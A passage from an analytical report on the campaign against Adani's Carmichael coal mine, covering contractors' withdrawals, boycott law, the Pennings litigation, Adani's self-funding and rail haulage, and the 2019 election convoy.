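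The dates are also inconclusive. On 3 November, the day after Fenn's remarks, Queensland's premier announced that she would veto the loan. Adani's evidence does not give the date of the meeting, so Downer's directors may already have known that the railway had probably lost its cheapest source of money.

Both explanations can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that Downer expected to earn A$100 million from the work if the mine went ahead, and thought the chance of that was even. The contract was then worth A$50 million to Downer on average. If the veto cut the chance to one in five, its average value fell to A$20 million. Protests that threatened to cost Downer A$30 million in other business would have been worth enduring before the veto but not after it.

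Downer had other business to protect. Downer (2018), a transcript of its next annual meeting, records that the company had A$42 billion of work in hand, so Adani's A$2 billion would have been less than 5% of the total. Much of its growth was coming from roads, trains and other services for governments. A shareholder at the meeting said Downer had walked away from Carmichael after "some pretty bad publicity". The chairman, Mike Harding, did not dispute this or give another reason. He said questions from "the Adani people" had gone on for hours at the previous year's meeting, although Market Forces had reported that he ended that meeting in just under an hour.

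Protest therefore seems the most likely reason for Downer's withdrawal, with the veto making it easier. Downer refused no other projects, and its view of coal did not change. Asked whether the experience had altered the company's attitude to new coal mines, Harding replied, "I don't think so, no."

Adani first took over Downer's role itself, as it had announced. Another contractor, MacKellar, later cleared the ground, stripped the topsoil and made the first cut. Market Forces quotes MacKellar as saying it then grew to provide most of the services at the mine.

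Adani told the court that losing Downer had forced it to reduce the mine from 30 million tonnes a year to 10 million, and that this had raised the capital cost per tonne by at least 15%. The Queensland Court of Appeal found this evidence too vague to rely on. Adani also had no bank loan for a bigger mine, and the affidavit did not explain how much of the reduction was due to that.

### Three engineering firms and a coach company

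AECOM, an American engineering company, was designing Adani's A$2.2 billion railway and was expected to stay until the line was built. In 2018 it finished a stage of the work and sent its staff home. Green Career's *AECOM off Adani work* quotes AECOM saying it had "demobilised", while Adani insisted the relationship continued. Mining Magazine's *Aecom completes Carmichael rail line contract* described the departure as the completion of a job, contradicting other outlets that said AECOM had ended or suspended its contract.

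Market Forces' *AECOM out! Adani loses last major engineering partner* called AECOM's departure a setback for Adani, but also mentioned that AECOM could not finish its work because it lacked access to the site. According to the reports cited earlier, AECOM was also trying to recover almost A$17 million from Adani. The disputed bill and lack of access would be good reasons for AECOM to stop work even without any protest.

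Adani's own evidence suggests that it lost little. An internal email about AECOM, quoted by the Queensland Court of Appeal, said Adani would "not be disadvantaged" if another firm took over, but Adani claimed a loss of A$49,000. The judgment does not give a date for AECOM's exit, and the sum is so small that it may concern a different job from the railway design. Calibre, a Brisbane engineering firm, led the detailed design of the line that Adani eventually built, and another firm, BG&E, worked on 122 km of it.

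The engineering firms Aurecon and GHD both depended on recruiting graduates who might object to coal. Aurecon, which had worked for the port, ended its work for Adani in October 2019. GHD announced that December that it had no ongoing obligations on the mine, but did not say whether it had given in to pressure or finished its contract.

Greyhound is the clearest case after Downer. The coach company was negotiating with one of Adani's contractors to carry workers to a construction site when school climate strikers called for a boycott in January 2020. Unlike the engineering companies, Greyhound sells tickets to the public. It dropped the negotiations. Adani put its loss at A$37,579.30. Another company, Go West, later won a five-year contract to drive workers between the airport, the camp and the mine.

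### Why Siemens stayed

Siemens signed its contract for the railway's signals on 10 December 2019. *Investors criticise Siemens over Adani contract* (Miller, 2020) puts its value at €18 million, or about A$30 million at the time. Protesters disrupted a rail industry dinner in Australia and targeted Siemens offices, according to Rail Express' *Siemens commits to Adani project*. Green Career's *Siemens sticks with Adani* reported that more than 57,000 Germans signed a petition against the contract. The chief executive, Joe Kaeser, said he had not known about such a small order and promised to review it.

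He announced his decision on 12 January 2020, during Australia's catastrophic bushfires. Kaeser (2020), in *Joe Kaeser on Adani Carmichael project*, gave several reasons for keeping the contract:

- Governments, courts and the Wangan and Jagalingou people had approved the mine.
- Competitors had bid for the signals, so the project would go ahead without Siemens.
- Siemens could not responsibly break a signed contract without neglecting its fiduciary duties, meaning the duties that managers owe to their company.

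Siemens had also secured the right to leave if Adani broke its environmental obligations.

The first reason is partly wrong, because the Wangan and Jagalingou were divided and no court had decided whether their vote amounted to free consent. The Wangan and Jagalingou Council called the numbers misleading in a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kaeser also relied on a letter from the resources minister, Matthew Canavan, who said that giving in to protesters would insult Australian workers. But Canavan wrote it on 18 December, eight days after Siemens had signed, so it can only have affected the decision to stay in the contract.

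The argument that a competitor would have taken the work is stronger, because Adani probably could have bought signals elsewhere. But almost any contractor could make the same argument, and if every supplier accepts work because another would, the owner can always get its railway built.

Kaeser overstated Siemens's legal obligation to fulfil the contract. A company that breaks a contract usually has to pay compensation, but its managers can decide that the damage to its reputation from keeping the contract would cost more. Siemens had 385,000 employees and could have afforded to compensate a customer for an €18 million order. Keeping the contract was still a reasonable commercial judgement, because Siemens sells equipment that customers depend on for decades, and Kaeser feared that they would trust it less if it abandoned one of them under pressure.

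Siemens delivered the signals, but in response to the campaign Kaeser set up a sustainability committee with outside members and the power to stop sensitive projects. In February, according to Mining Weekly, he told reporters that the outcome would "certainly be different" if Siemens could choose freely again. He also called it "almost grotesque" that activists had singled out a company with Siemens's climate commitments.

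### What separates the leavers from the stayers

| Company | Work | Position when pressed | What it did | Who did the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downer | Building and operating the mine | Letters of award but no final agreement | Left in 2017 | Adani, then largely MacKellar |
| AECOM | Railway design | Had completed a stage | Left in 2018 | Calibre and BG&E, on a shorter line |
| Aurecon | Port engineering | Already working | Left in 2019 | Unknown |
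| GHD | Engineering | Already working | Said in 2019 that it had no ongoing obligations | Unknown |
| Greyhound | Carrying workers | Negotiating | Left in 2020 | Go West has a similar contract |
| Siemens | Railway signals | Signed | Stayed | – |
| BMD | Building part of the railway | Signed | Stayed | – |
| Martinus Rail | Building part of the railway | Signed | Stayed | – |
| Wagners | Materials for roads, camps and dams | Signed | Stayed | – |
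| MacKellar | Digging | Signed | Stayed | – |

The share of a company's income that came from Carmichael explains more of the difference than its size does. Downer could do without Adani far more easily than MacKellar could. Neither factor explains why Siemens stayed, since it was the biggest company in the table and could also have managed without the contract.

Region helps explain some cases. BMD, Wagners and MacKellar are Queensland companies, and many of their workers and customers wanted the mine. Wagners also had an advantage over outside competitors because it supplies heavy material that is expensive to transport over long distances. FKG, a Queensland builder that had contracted with Adani, may have been an exception, as Galilee Blockade claimed in April 2020 that its protests against the company had succeeded.

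A high public profile made companies easier to pressure but did not guarantee that they would leave the project. Greyhound sold bus tickets to the people threatening it, whereas few of those petitioning Siemens, a much better-known company, were customers for its railway signals.

Having a signed contract best distinguishes the five companies that stayed from the five that left. All five that stayed had signed. Among those that left, Downer and Greyhound were still negotiating, and AECOM had reached the end of a stage. No public evidence shows that any of the five left partway through a job it was bound to finish, although Adani alleged that AECOM had "purportedly terminated" a services contract.

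This does not prove that signing made them stay. A company that signed with Adani in 2019 already knew about the protests and had decided to put up with them, while companies that were more worried probably never bid. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of this self-selection from the effect of the contract.

Protests also made the remaining contractors more expensive. Adani's security budget for the mine and railway rose from A$1 million to A$5 million, and Bravus' *Anti-coal activist Ben Pennings agrees to court orders* (2025) says some suppliers had to pay for their own security. Adani claimed that contractors charged it more to make up for the disruption. BMD's difficulty in finding insurance also raised its costs. These expenses did not stop the mine, but Adani decided to sue over the tactics that caused some of them.

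### Secondary boycotts

Australia already had a law that seemed to fit the campaign. A secondary boycott is concerted action that hinders one company's trade with another in order to harm the second. Section 45D of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 prohibits it when four conditions are met:

1. Two or more people act together.
2. They hinder or prevent a company from supplying a business or buying from it.
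3. One of their purposes is to cause that business substantial loss or damage.
4. Their conduct has that effect, or is likely to.

Protesters who blockade Downer to stop it working for Adani may well meet all four conditions. It is more doubtful that a polite letter "hinders" Downer, because a company that changes its mind after hearing an argument is still free to trade.

Parliament aimed the ban on secondary boycotts mainly at trade unions. Section 45DD exempts conduct whose dominant purpose is substantially related to environmental or consumer protection, as long as it is not industrial action. Campaigners who mainly want to prevent emissions or protect the Great Barrier Reef can therefore ask a contractor to boycott a mine. Workers who refuse to handle the mine's equipment as industrial action cannot use this exemption, even if their main purpose is to protect the Reef.

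Courts applying the exemption look for a campaign's dominant purpose, and a campaign may have several purposes. Some opponents of Carmichael cared most about the traditional owners' rights, which section 45DD does not mention. In *Rural Export & Trading (WA) Pty Ltd v Hahnheuser* (2008), the Full Federal Court would not apply the exemption to an activist who had contaminated feed for export sheep, because his concern for the animals did not count as environmental protection. The exemption also applies only to the boycott provisions, so it does not permit trespass or threats of violence.

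In November 2019 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, told the Queensland Resources Council that his government was looking for ways to outlaw campaigns against companies that served the resources industry. He presented the campaigns as a threat to the livelihoods of people in lawful businesses. He did not publish a bill or say exactly what he would prohibit. The obvious change would have been to remove or narrow the environmental exemption.

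Supporters of a new ban could argue that unions and environmentalists should face the same rules when they cause the same damage. That complaint is fair, but Parliament could also address it by giving unions more freedom. Opponents objected that people are entitled to tell a bank or builder which customers they would prefer it not to serve. A ban might also have conflicted with the freedom of political communication that Australia's High Court has found in the constitution.

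Even a strict ban would have applied to people organising a boycott, not to a bank that read the news and decided on its own not to lend. Morrison's government lost office in May 2022 without introducing a bill.

### What Adani had to prove against Pennings

When Adani sued Pennings in 2020, it relied on older civil wrongs that courts had developed through earlier cases. None of the claims that the judges summarised relied on the boycott law, where the environmental exemption would have been an obvious defence.

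| Claim | What Adani broadly had to prove | Conduct that would normally be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidence | The information was secret, Pennings received it in circumstances that obliged him to keep it so, and he misused it or threatened to | Finding a contractor's name in a news report and writing to it |
| Inducing breach of contract | He knowingly persuaded somebody to break a contract, and Adani lost by it | Persuading a company not to sign or renew |
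| Intimidation | He threatened a contractor with an unlawful act, and the contractor gave in, to Adani's cost | Warning a company of bad press or a peaceful protest in the street |
| Conspiracy | He agreed with others to harm Adani by unlawful means, or by lawful means with harm as the main purpose | Joining others in a lawful campaign whose main purpose is to limit climate change |

Campaigners have another reason to approach contractors early (second row). Persuading a contractor not to sign does not induce a breach of contract, but anyone who makes unlawful threats during negotiations can still be liable for intimidation.

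Trespass is not in the table because it is a wrong against whoever occupies the property. If protesters entered Downer's offices, Downer, not Adani, could sue them for trespass. To sue, Adani would have to show that threats to its contractors had also harmed Adani.

Pennings admitted some of the allegations that protesters had occupied worksites or obstructed access to them. The companies affected included Downer, AECOM and Wagners, according to the Supreme Court of Queensland's earlier judgment in *Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Pennings* (June 2021). He also admitted that he had been a spokesperson for Galilee Blockade and could control what it published online. He did not admit misusing confidential information.

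That allegation concerned the group's "Dob In" campaign, which invited people to report what they knew about Adani and its contractors. Members of the public can normally tell anyone that they saw a company's truck on a road, but an employee who passes on a tender document usually breaches a duty of confidence. An outsider who knowingly receives and uses the document may also be liable. Campaigners who used leaks against insurers and engineers ran some of the same legal risk, even if they had not asked for the leaks.

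### The refused search of his home

Adani's lawyers warned Galilee Blockade in February 2017 that they would go to court if it misused confidential information. Pennings answered with a defiant video. Adani then waited more than three years, until 5 June 2020, to apply for a search order.

A search order is a civil court's permission to enter premises and preserve evidence before the other side can destroy it, and the judge hears the request without that side present. Adani wanted four people, two of them its own solicitors, to search the house where Pennings lived with his partner and children. The searchers would have had two days and could have copied or removed electronic devices.

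To get the order under Queensland's rules, Adani had to show that it had a strong initial case, that it faced serious loss, and that Pennings held important evidence and might destroy it. Justice Jean Dalton refused the order on 22 June, and three appeal judges refused it again on 17 August, calling the evidence "wholly inadequate".

Adani's barrister accepted that the protesters might have learned the contractors' names from public sources. Adani had one stronger example, a protest in September 2019 at a remote railway site whose location it said was secret. But Adani did not claim that Pennings was there, and nothing showed that he kept Adani's documents at home. The Queensland Court of Appeal also noted that a search of the home would affect his partner and children, whose devices the searchers might take.

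Adani had put the family under surveillance before applying. In *Adani vs Pennings DROPPED in Supreme Court* (2025), Stop Adani says people hired for the surveillance followed Pennings's nine-year-old daughter on her way to school, and accepts that this was legal. Adani told the court that it wanted to identify vulnerable people who might be present during a search. In June 2021 Justice Susan Brown wrote that she could understand why Pennings was upset, but that his posts tended to dramatise and mischaracterise what Adani did.

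### The injunction and the shrinking claim

Adani did better with its next application. On 11 September 2020 Justice Glenn Martin granted an injunction ordering Pennings to remove online material and stop seeking or using Adani's confidential information. The order was interim, meant to apply until a trial. It was in force for the final 15 months before the first export cargo was ready, when disruption to the builders could still have delayed the mine. This gave Adani much of the practical protection it wanted without having to prove its case.

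Adani's evidence was also stronger by June 2021, when Justice Brown found that some of it supported the company's claim that insiders had passed on information in breach of their duties. That evidence included Pennings' remarks to journalists. Adani also pointed to a protest against Iplex, a pipe company, while Iplex's tender for the mine was supposed to be secret. The finding is consistent with the refusal of the search order, because such an order required much stronger proof. Brown left it to a trial to decide whether Pennings had obtained and misused any such information.

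Adani had more trouble connecting the protests to its losses. In December 2021 another Supreme Court judge, Justice Callaghan, let Adani postpone giving details about the alleged leaks, since Pennings knew more about his sources than Adani did. But he would not allow the same delay for details of the contractors that had ended their dealings, because he reasoned that Adani must know who they were.

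Three years later Pennings asked the court to end the case as an abuse of process. Adani had dropped a main claim, that he had received and misused confidential information, and had changed its account of its losses. On 6 December 2024 Brown refused to end the case and kept the injunction in place, but struck out large parts of Adani's statement of claim, the document setting out its allegations. According to *Action against protestor* (2025), a summary in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, Proctor, Adani's solicitor had to swear that there was a reasonable case concerning Downer before Adani could file a new version.

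Both sides welcomed the ruling. Barton, in *Activist happy as claims struck out of Adani legal saga*, quotes Pennings saying that the court had struck out the "vast majority" of the allegations. A Bravus spokesperson replied that Pennings had been wholly or largely unsuccessful at every stage. The spokesperson's account omits Adani's application for a search order, which the company lost twice shortly before filing its claim.

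Pennings had won a good deal, but Brown had not found the allegations false, and she allowed Adani to rewrite and resubmit them. According to Stop Adani, she called parts of the document "confused" and "embarrassing". Lawyers call a claim embarrassing when it is too unclear to answer properly.

Her comments on conspiracy mattered more for other campaigners. In the passage that Stop Adani quotes, she said Adani's claim would fail if the evidence showed only an intention to stop mines as part of a campaign against climate change. As with the boycott exemption, much depended on the protesters' main purpose. Stopping a coal mine always harms its owner, so a trial judge would still have had to decide whether that harm was the aim or a consequence.

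### Downer's documents and the settlement

Adani now had to show why Downer had left. The best evidence was in Downer's files, so Adani served two notices requiring Downer to produce documents. Downer objected that the notices were burdensome, vague and partly irrelevant, and that some material was confidential or legally privileged. Level 27 Chambers, a group of barristers whose members took part in the case, explains that the objections suspended the notices until a court dealt with them. In 2025 Adani asked the court to enforce the second notice. The court stressed that a company outside a lawsuit should not have to search its files as widely as the parties do. Requests to such a company must be specific and directly relevant.

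Stop Adani says Adani issued subpoenas to more than 25 former and potential contractors and planned to cross-examine about 40 senior people, including Harding. The campaign also says that in October 2025 the court refused to make Pennings answer wide-ranging questions about Galilee Blockade. Bravus says he failed to win an exemption from giving evidence that might incriminate him. Both accounts can be true, because a court can reject one set of questions without excusing a defendant from giving evidence altogether.

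The case ended on 27 November 2025. Pennings agreed never to seek Adani's confidential information or ask others for it. Adani dropped its claims and did not pursue him for legal costs. He remains free to protest lawfully and to campaign against the mine, as Business Standard reported.

Pennings' supporters called the result a victory. They say the damages claim fell from A$600 million to A$6 million over five versions before Adani dropped it. They describe the case as a SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", which aims to silence a critic through cost and stress. More than 20,000 people gave A$1.2 million for his defence. Stop Adani estimates that Adani spent over A$10 million, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

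Bravus presented the same settlement as a success. Its chief operating officer, Mick Crowe, said the damages claim was "never about the money" and that the company had only wanted Pennings to stop seeking its information and using it to harass contractors. Bravus' statement describes the agreement as both court orders and undertakings, while Stop Adani calls it a voluntary undertaking. The difference matters little in practice, because breaking an undertaking given to a court can be punished much like breaking an order.

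Each side is right about part of the result. Adani obtained a permanent version of what its lawyers had demanded in 2017, which is more than the "very minor" restriction Stop Adani describes. But it recovered no damages and won no general ban on pressing its contractors, and Crowe's remark about money is hard to believe given that Adani had claimed A$600 million from one man. The SLAPP label is unproven because the court declined to find an abuse of process, although five years of litigation would discourage many people from doing what Pennings did.

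No court decided whether Pennings had misused confidential information, intimidated a contractor or joined a conspiracy. The courts also did not decide how much money Adani had lost or why Downer, AECOM and Greyhound had left. The settlement ended Adani's attempt to find out, so Harding never had to explain Downer's decision under oath.

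## How the mine was built without them

By the middle of 2018 Adani had permission to dig at Carmichael but no bank, no public loan and no main contractor. Campaigners expected the project to fail. Over the next two years Adani redesigned it to need fewer outside companies and paid for much of what remained itself. Governments helped, most visibly after the federal election of May 2019.

### A smaller mine and a shorter railway

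On 13 September 2018 Lucas Dow, the chief executive of Adani Mining, dropped the plan for a 388 km railway to the port and instead proposed about 200 km of track that would join the existing coal network (Bravus, *Adani announces rail design change for accelerated delivery*, 2018).

The change depended on the gauge, the distance between the rails. Adani had planned a standard-gauge line of 1,435 mm, but Queensland's coal network uses a narrow gauge of 1,067 mm. Adani's trains could not have run on that network, so it would have had to lay its own track all the way to the sea. With narrow gauge, it could build about half the distance and use someone else's railway for the rest.

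The planned mine shrank too, to about 10 million tonnes a year at first and 27.5 million later, although its approvals still allowed 60 million. The new railway could carry 40 million tonnes, which left room for other mines even if Carmichael reached its new target. Fortune's *The World's Most Controversial Coal Mine Is Preparing to Break Ground* (2018) quoted Tim Buckley, an energy analyst and prominent critic of the mine, who warned that a 10 million tonne mine could open the way to 300 million tonnes a year from the whole basin.

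Rail Express' *Carmichael mine and rail fully financed and ready to go* reported that Dow put the initial cost at A$2 billion, against A$16.5 billion for the original plan. That comparison exaggerates what changed in 2018, because Adani had already cut the plan. In late 2017 The Conversation's *The Queensland election outcome is a death knell for Adani's coal mine* described a mine of about 25 million tonnes that needed A$2 billion, plus A$3.3 billion for the railway. Firstpost's *Adani to fully fund its troubled coal mine and rail project* gave the previous year's cost as A$4 billion, of which Adani had hoped to borrow just under half. The redesign therefore reduced the initial cost by roughly A$2–3 billion, mostly by building less track.

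A small mine usually costs more for each tonne it can produce. Carmichael's first stage cost less:

A$16.5 billion ÷ 60 million tonnes = A$275 per tonne of yearly output

A$2 billion ÷ 10 million tonnes = A$200 per tonne of yearly output

The saving came from using a railway and a port that already existed.

These dates cast doubt on Adani's claim in court that losing Downer had forced it to shrink the mine. Crikey, an Australian news site, reports that Adani dated the cut to late 2017 but was still announcing a mine of 27.5 million tonnes, with a slower start, in September 2018.

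### A railway company that could not say no

The new design made Adani dependent on Aurizon, the freight company that owns the existing coal network. Aurizon was a possible target for the campaign because it had shareholders and a reputation to protect, but the law limited its freedom to refuse Adani. In its *Announcement by Adani Mining and Regulatory Process*, Aurizon pointed out that it had to consider every request to use or join its network, under rules approved by the Queensland Competition Authority. Regulators impose duties like this on railways because a mine usually has only one line within reach, and the line's owner could otherwise decide which mines survive.

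Campaigners pressed Aurizon anyway, and hundreds of people protested in Brisbane on the day of its annual meeting in October 2019. According to Market Forces' *Aurizon AGM dominated by Adani concerns* (2019), UniSuper, a pension fund that had been Aurizon's biggest shareholder, had asked the company to do no more than "meet the minimum legal requirements" for Adani, and then sold most of its shares. By August 2020 Aurizon and Adani still had no access agreement, partly because it was unclear who should pay for extra passing loops on a busy line. The campaign could encourage delay, but Aurizon could not refuse Adani outright as banks had.

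Aurizon later wanted similar rules for Adani. By October 2025, it was one of the companies asking the competition authority to regulate access to Adani's port, according to *Adani royalty discrepancy*, a briefing note by Campbell (2025) for the Australia Institute.

### Adani pays for the mine itself

On 29 November 2018 Dow told a lunch for miners and suppliers in Mackay that the mine and railway would be "100% financed through the Adani Group's resources". He said work would begin "without requiring a cent of Australian taxpayer dollars" (Adani, 2018).

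Once Adani funded the mine itself, campaigners lost their main reason for pressing banks over it. An owner that uses its own money does not need a lender to agree that the coal will repay the cost. Mining companies with enough money often pay for mines this way, and Adani's case was unusual only because it had spent years looking for lenders.

In March 2018 a former head of equity research at Citigroup said the reluctance of banks was no longer an insurmountable hurdle, because the Adani family could afford to pay for the mine, according to Hasham (2018), in *Adani owner rich enough to fund Carmichael mine himself, analyst says*. In 2017, however, The Conversation's "death knell" article had argued that the group had virtually no capacity to put in more equity, since the net debt of Adani Enterprises, its main listed company, exceeded its market value. That argument was reasonable for a project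 costing A$5.3 billion, but weaker once the first stage cost A$2 billion.

The announcement also met some fair scepticism, because Adani had missed many deadlines and would not say when construction would start. But by September 2020 Adani claimed to have awarded contracts worth more than A$1 billion, according to Argus' *Adani pushes ahead with Australian coal mine*. They included A$100 million to Martinus Rail for the track and another A$220 million for bridges and other civil works.

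### Buying its own trains

Besides access to Aurizon's track, Adani needed a company to run trains on it. No law required anyone to provide this service, called haulage. Market Forces' *Companies that could make or break the Carmichael Coal Project* identified only three companies in Australia equipped for the job: Aurizon, Pacific National and Genesee & Wyoming. Refusals hurt most in small markets like this one. Genesee & Wyoming ruled itself out in 2019, and campaigners concentrated on the other two.

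Adani responded by setting up its own rail haulage business. At the end of 2019 Adani Ports, the group's listed ports company, created a firm in Singapore to own it. Adani recruited a former senior manager of both Aurizon and Pacific National. The new business, the Bowen Rail Company, launched publicly on 18 August 2020 with four locomotives on order and plans to hire 50 people. Dale Last, the local state MP, praised its jobs and "over 150 years of combined experience" in parliament (Last, 2020). The company's website mentioned neither Adani nor Carmichael, according to Market Forces' *Adani forced to haul its own coal* (2020).

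Market Forces presented this as proof that no haulier would work for the mine. Railway Gazette, a trade publication, reported only that Adani had apparently failed to agree terms with the existing operators, which could equally mean that they disagreed over price. Adani also had a commercial reason to run its own trains. Hauliers normally want take-or-pay contracts, like those the port has with its users. Coal prices were very low in 2020, and Argus noted that Bowen Rail freed Adani from such a commitment.

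The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank critical of the mine, estimated that the first locomotives and wagons would add A$200 million to the initial cost, a tenth of the A$2 billion budget. That figure overstates the extra cost over the life of the mine, because an outside haulier would also have bought trains and charged Adani for using them. The campaign made Adani find the money early and learn a new business, but it didn't necessarily make each tonne much more expensive to move.

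The table shows what each change did to the campaign's targets.

| What Adani had needed | Who could withhold it | How Adani escaped | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several billion dollars in loans | Banks and NAIF | A cheaper first stage, paid for by the group | The group's own cash and credit |
| A new railway to the sea | Lenders and a large builder | A shorter line joined to existing track | Access that Aurizon had to negotiate |
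| A main mining contractor | Downer | Managing the mine itself | Smaller contractors such as MacKellar |
| Haulage | Three train operators | Its own rail company | Locomotives, wagons and drivers |

Insurance is missing because self-funding did not solve that problem.

### Why the family paid when banks would not

A bank and the Adani family could look at the same mine and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

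In 2018 the Adani group said it had already put A$3.3 billion into its Australian businesses, including the port. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, estimated that Adani had spent about A$2 billion to acquire the mine site. He suspected that it was unwilling either to write this off or to risk much more (Quiggin, 2017). His theory better explains why Adani spent years promising to build the mine without starting construction than why it eventually went ahead.

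Money already spent can still make finishing a project look sensible. Quiggin returned to the question in 2019, in The Conversation's *Explaining Adani*, and cited an estimate that the mine would earn US$16 a tonne, or US$160 million a year. He called this an 8% return on US$2 billion. But the mine's initial cost was 2 billion Australian dollars, about US$1.46 billion at the exchange rate Firstpost used, which makes the return about 11%. Counting the A$2 billion already spent halves it:

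US$160 million ÷ US$1.46 billion ≈ 11%

US$160 million ÷ US$2.92 billion ≈ 5.5%

A buyer of the whole project at cost would have earned the lower figure, while the Adanis could earn the higher one on the money they had yet to spend. Both figures leave out overheads and depreciation, and Quiggin doubted that the mine would last more than a decade. Earning US$160 million a year for ten years would recover the initial cost with very little profit, which is a poor prospect for a lender but perhaps tolerable for an owner facing a large write-off.

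The port gave the family another reason to build. According to Deccan Herald's *Adani's billionaire brother starts to retreat as scrutiny builds*, a family trust was the port's ultimate owner, so the family would receive the port charges that a bank lending to the mine would treat as a cost. If Carmichael shipped 10 million tonnes a year through a berth that would otherwise stand idle, a hypothetical charge of A$5 a tonne would bring the port A$50 million a year. The businesses already supported one another. IEEFA's *Escalating Financial Risk of Adani's Abbot Point Coal Terminal* (2017) found that port companies had advanced A$182 million to the Carmichael railway proposal.

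Adani's power stations in India were supposed to be the mine's customers, and Dow said the group would use all the coal from the first stage itself. According to RenewEconomy, supporters of this "pit-to-plug" strategy argued that the market price of coal hardly mattered, because the group would earn its profit on electricity. But if Carmichael coal costs US$60 a tonne delivered to India and similar coal sells there for US$50, the group loses US$10 a tonne by using its own, whichever subsidiary records the loss. Owning the mine does still protect a power station against rising prices.

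The planned customers also changed. In 2017 Adani's huge coal plant at Mundra was in financial trouble, and Quiggin thought that without it the group could not burn even the output of the mine's first stage. Adani then pointed to a new plant in the state of Jharkhand that would sell power to Bangladesh. Shortly before India's 2019 election, Narendra Modi's government made that project a special economic zone, which would save Adani billions in taxes, according to The Conversation's *If the Adani mine gets built, it will be thanks to politicians*. But government export data collected by Campbell show that 2023 was the only year in which most of Carmichael's coal went to India. In 2024 and 2025 most went to China. Adani's own demand for coal may have helped to justify building the mine, but the mine did not depend on it for long.

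Family control made all these reasons easier to act on. Gautam Adani could weigh the mine, port and power stations together, while each lender had to judge one loan. His estimated wealth was A$7 billion in 2019, so a A$2 billion mine was a large risk even for him, although outside shareholders in the group's listed companies carried part of it. Quiggin wondered whether he was determined not to be pushed around, a motive that would never have led a syndicate of 30 banks to build a mine. Nobody outside the family can test that explanation.

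### Refusing a mine and financing its owner

The group's "own resources" included money that it had borrowed. Most of the banks that refused Carmichael had ruled out lending to the project, and they remained free to lend to the companies above it. Bowen Rail shows how this worked:

1. International banks arrange a bond sale for Adani Ports. Investors buy because its ten Indian ports earn steady income.
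2. Adani Ports owns the Bowen Rail Company.
3. Bowen Rail buys locomotives to carry Carmichael's coal.

No bank has broken its promise not to finance the mine. Market Forces identified seven that had refused to finance it while arranging bonds for Adani Ports: DBS, JP Morgan, Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank, Barclays, Citi and Credit Suisse. In July 2020 Adani Ports raised A$2.15 billion from another bond sale. The bondholders included Pimco, a subsidiary of the insurer Allianz, which had one of the stronger coal policies on the campaign's list.

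Market Forces told supporters that funding Adani Ports "IS funding Carmichael". Its evidence was weaker than that, since the same article said only that the trains "could have already utilised" the company's money. The first trains were also estimated to cost A$200 million, less than a tenth of the July bond. The stronger argument does not depend on tracing particular dollars. If a bond pays for a crane in Gujarat that Adani Ports would otherwise have bought with its own cash, the company can spend that cash on locomotives in Queensland. A bank can therefore make the coal easier to fund even if it forbids the use of its loan for coal.

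A useful promise would therefore have to cover the borrower's behaviour as well as the loan. A bank could require Adani Ports, as a condition of its loan, to put no money into Carmichael from any source. Other Adani companies could still fund the mine, so the promise would have to cover the whole group to rule that out. Campaigners found such a promise hard to get because it could mean losing a client with ports, airports, power stations and a large renewable energy business, rather than just the few fees a global bank would earn from one Australian mine.

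Owners can also move a project between companies faster than campaigners can win new promises. *Bowen Rail Company* (Market Forces, July 2021) reported that Adani Ports was transferring the haulage operation. In December 2025 Adani Ports took over NQXT, the terminal that ships Carmichael's coal, so any bank that had relied on the company's distance from the mine can no longer do so.

### The convoy and the 2019 election

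Although Adani could fund the mine itself, it still needed Queensland's Labor government to approve two plans, one to protect the black-throated finch and one to manage groundwater. Federal Labor, led by Bill Shorten, was expected to win the election on 18 May 2019. It had repeatedly changed its position on the mine as it tried to keep the support of both inner-city voters who opposed coal and mining towns that depended on it. Hasham had noted that a self-funded mine would make it harder to keep both groups, because Labor could no longer assume that the project would fail financially.

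In April Bob Brown, the former leader of the Greens, led a convoy from Tasmania to central Queensland. He had made his name in the campaign against the Franklin dam, and his foundation was a founding member of the Stop Adani Alliance. In Clermont, a mining town south-east of the mine, local coal supporters met the convoy with a rally of their own. The convoy then drove to Canberra.

The Coalition won the election, and Labor did badly in the coal seats. After preferences, the swing to the Coalition was about 12 percentage points in Capricornia (which includes Clermont), 11 in Dawson and 8 in both Flynn and Herbert. It was about 4 points in Queensland as a whole and little more than 1 nationally. Politicians in both main parties blamed the convoy for Labor's poor result.

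The swings alone don't support that conclusion. Labor also lost more than 9 points in Hunter, a coal seat in New South Wales far from the confrontation in Clermont, which suggests many mining voters had turned against Labor over coal in general or over other issues. Labor lost ground in places without coal mines too, including northern Tasmania. Comparing national polls from before and after the convoy cannot settle the question, because the polls wrongly showed Labor ahead throughout the campaign.

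The convoy cannot explain the whole result either. The Coalition won 77 of 151 seats and Labor 68. Of the four Queensland seats above, only Herbert changed hands, and Labor had held it by 37 votes. If Labor had won all four, the Coalition would have fallen to 73 seats and lost its majority, but Labor would have had only 72.

Labor's own review, led by Craig Emerson and Jay Weatherill and published that November, blamed the defeat on weak strategy, a crowded policy agenda and an unpopular leader. It also found that Labor's ambiguous language on Adani, anti-coal rhetoric and a Coalition campaign tying Labor to the Greens had together badly damaged the party in mining communities. The convoy fits that account because it helped make the Greens prominent in those voters' minds, but the review does not attribute any of the swing to it.

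There is less survey evidence than the political argument implies. In the Australian Election Study, taken after the vote, 24% of voters named the economy as their most important issue, 22% named health and 21% named environmental issues. The survey had roughly 2,000 respondents across 151 seats, or about 13 per seat, so it provides almost no information about the towns the convoy visited. Rebecca Colvin, a social scientist at the Australian National University, studied the convoy as a conflict between social identities, in which the mine could come to stand for a region and its way of life. A protest could plausibly strengthen support for a coal mine in this way, but this does not show how many votes changed.

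Brown rejected the blame. He and his supporters pointed to Labor's equivocation and to Clive Palmer, a mining magnate who spent more than A$60 million on advertising, much of it against Shorten. Palmer owned Waratah Coal, which wanted its own mine in the Galilee Basin. The Greens' Senate vote in Queensland also rose by about three points. This reply is convincing about the national result, but less so about Clermont. The Greens could gain votes across the state despite a backlash in the coal towns, and Brown's critics were mostly talking about those towns.

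The convoy probably hardened opinion in places where Labor was already losing support, though how many votes it changed is unknown. It was a poor way to influence the Queensland Labor government, the remaining decision-maker on the mine, because it took the argument to the part of the state where that government had most to lose by obstructing the project.

### Two approvals in four weeks

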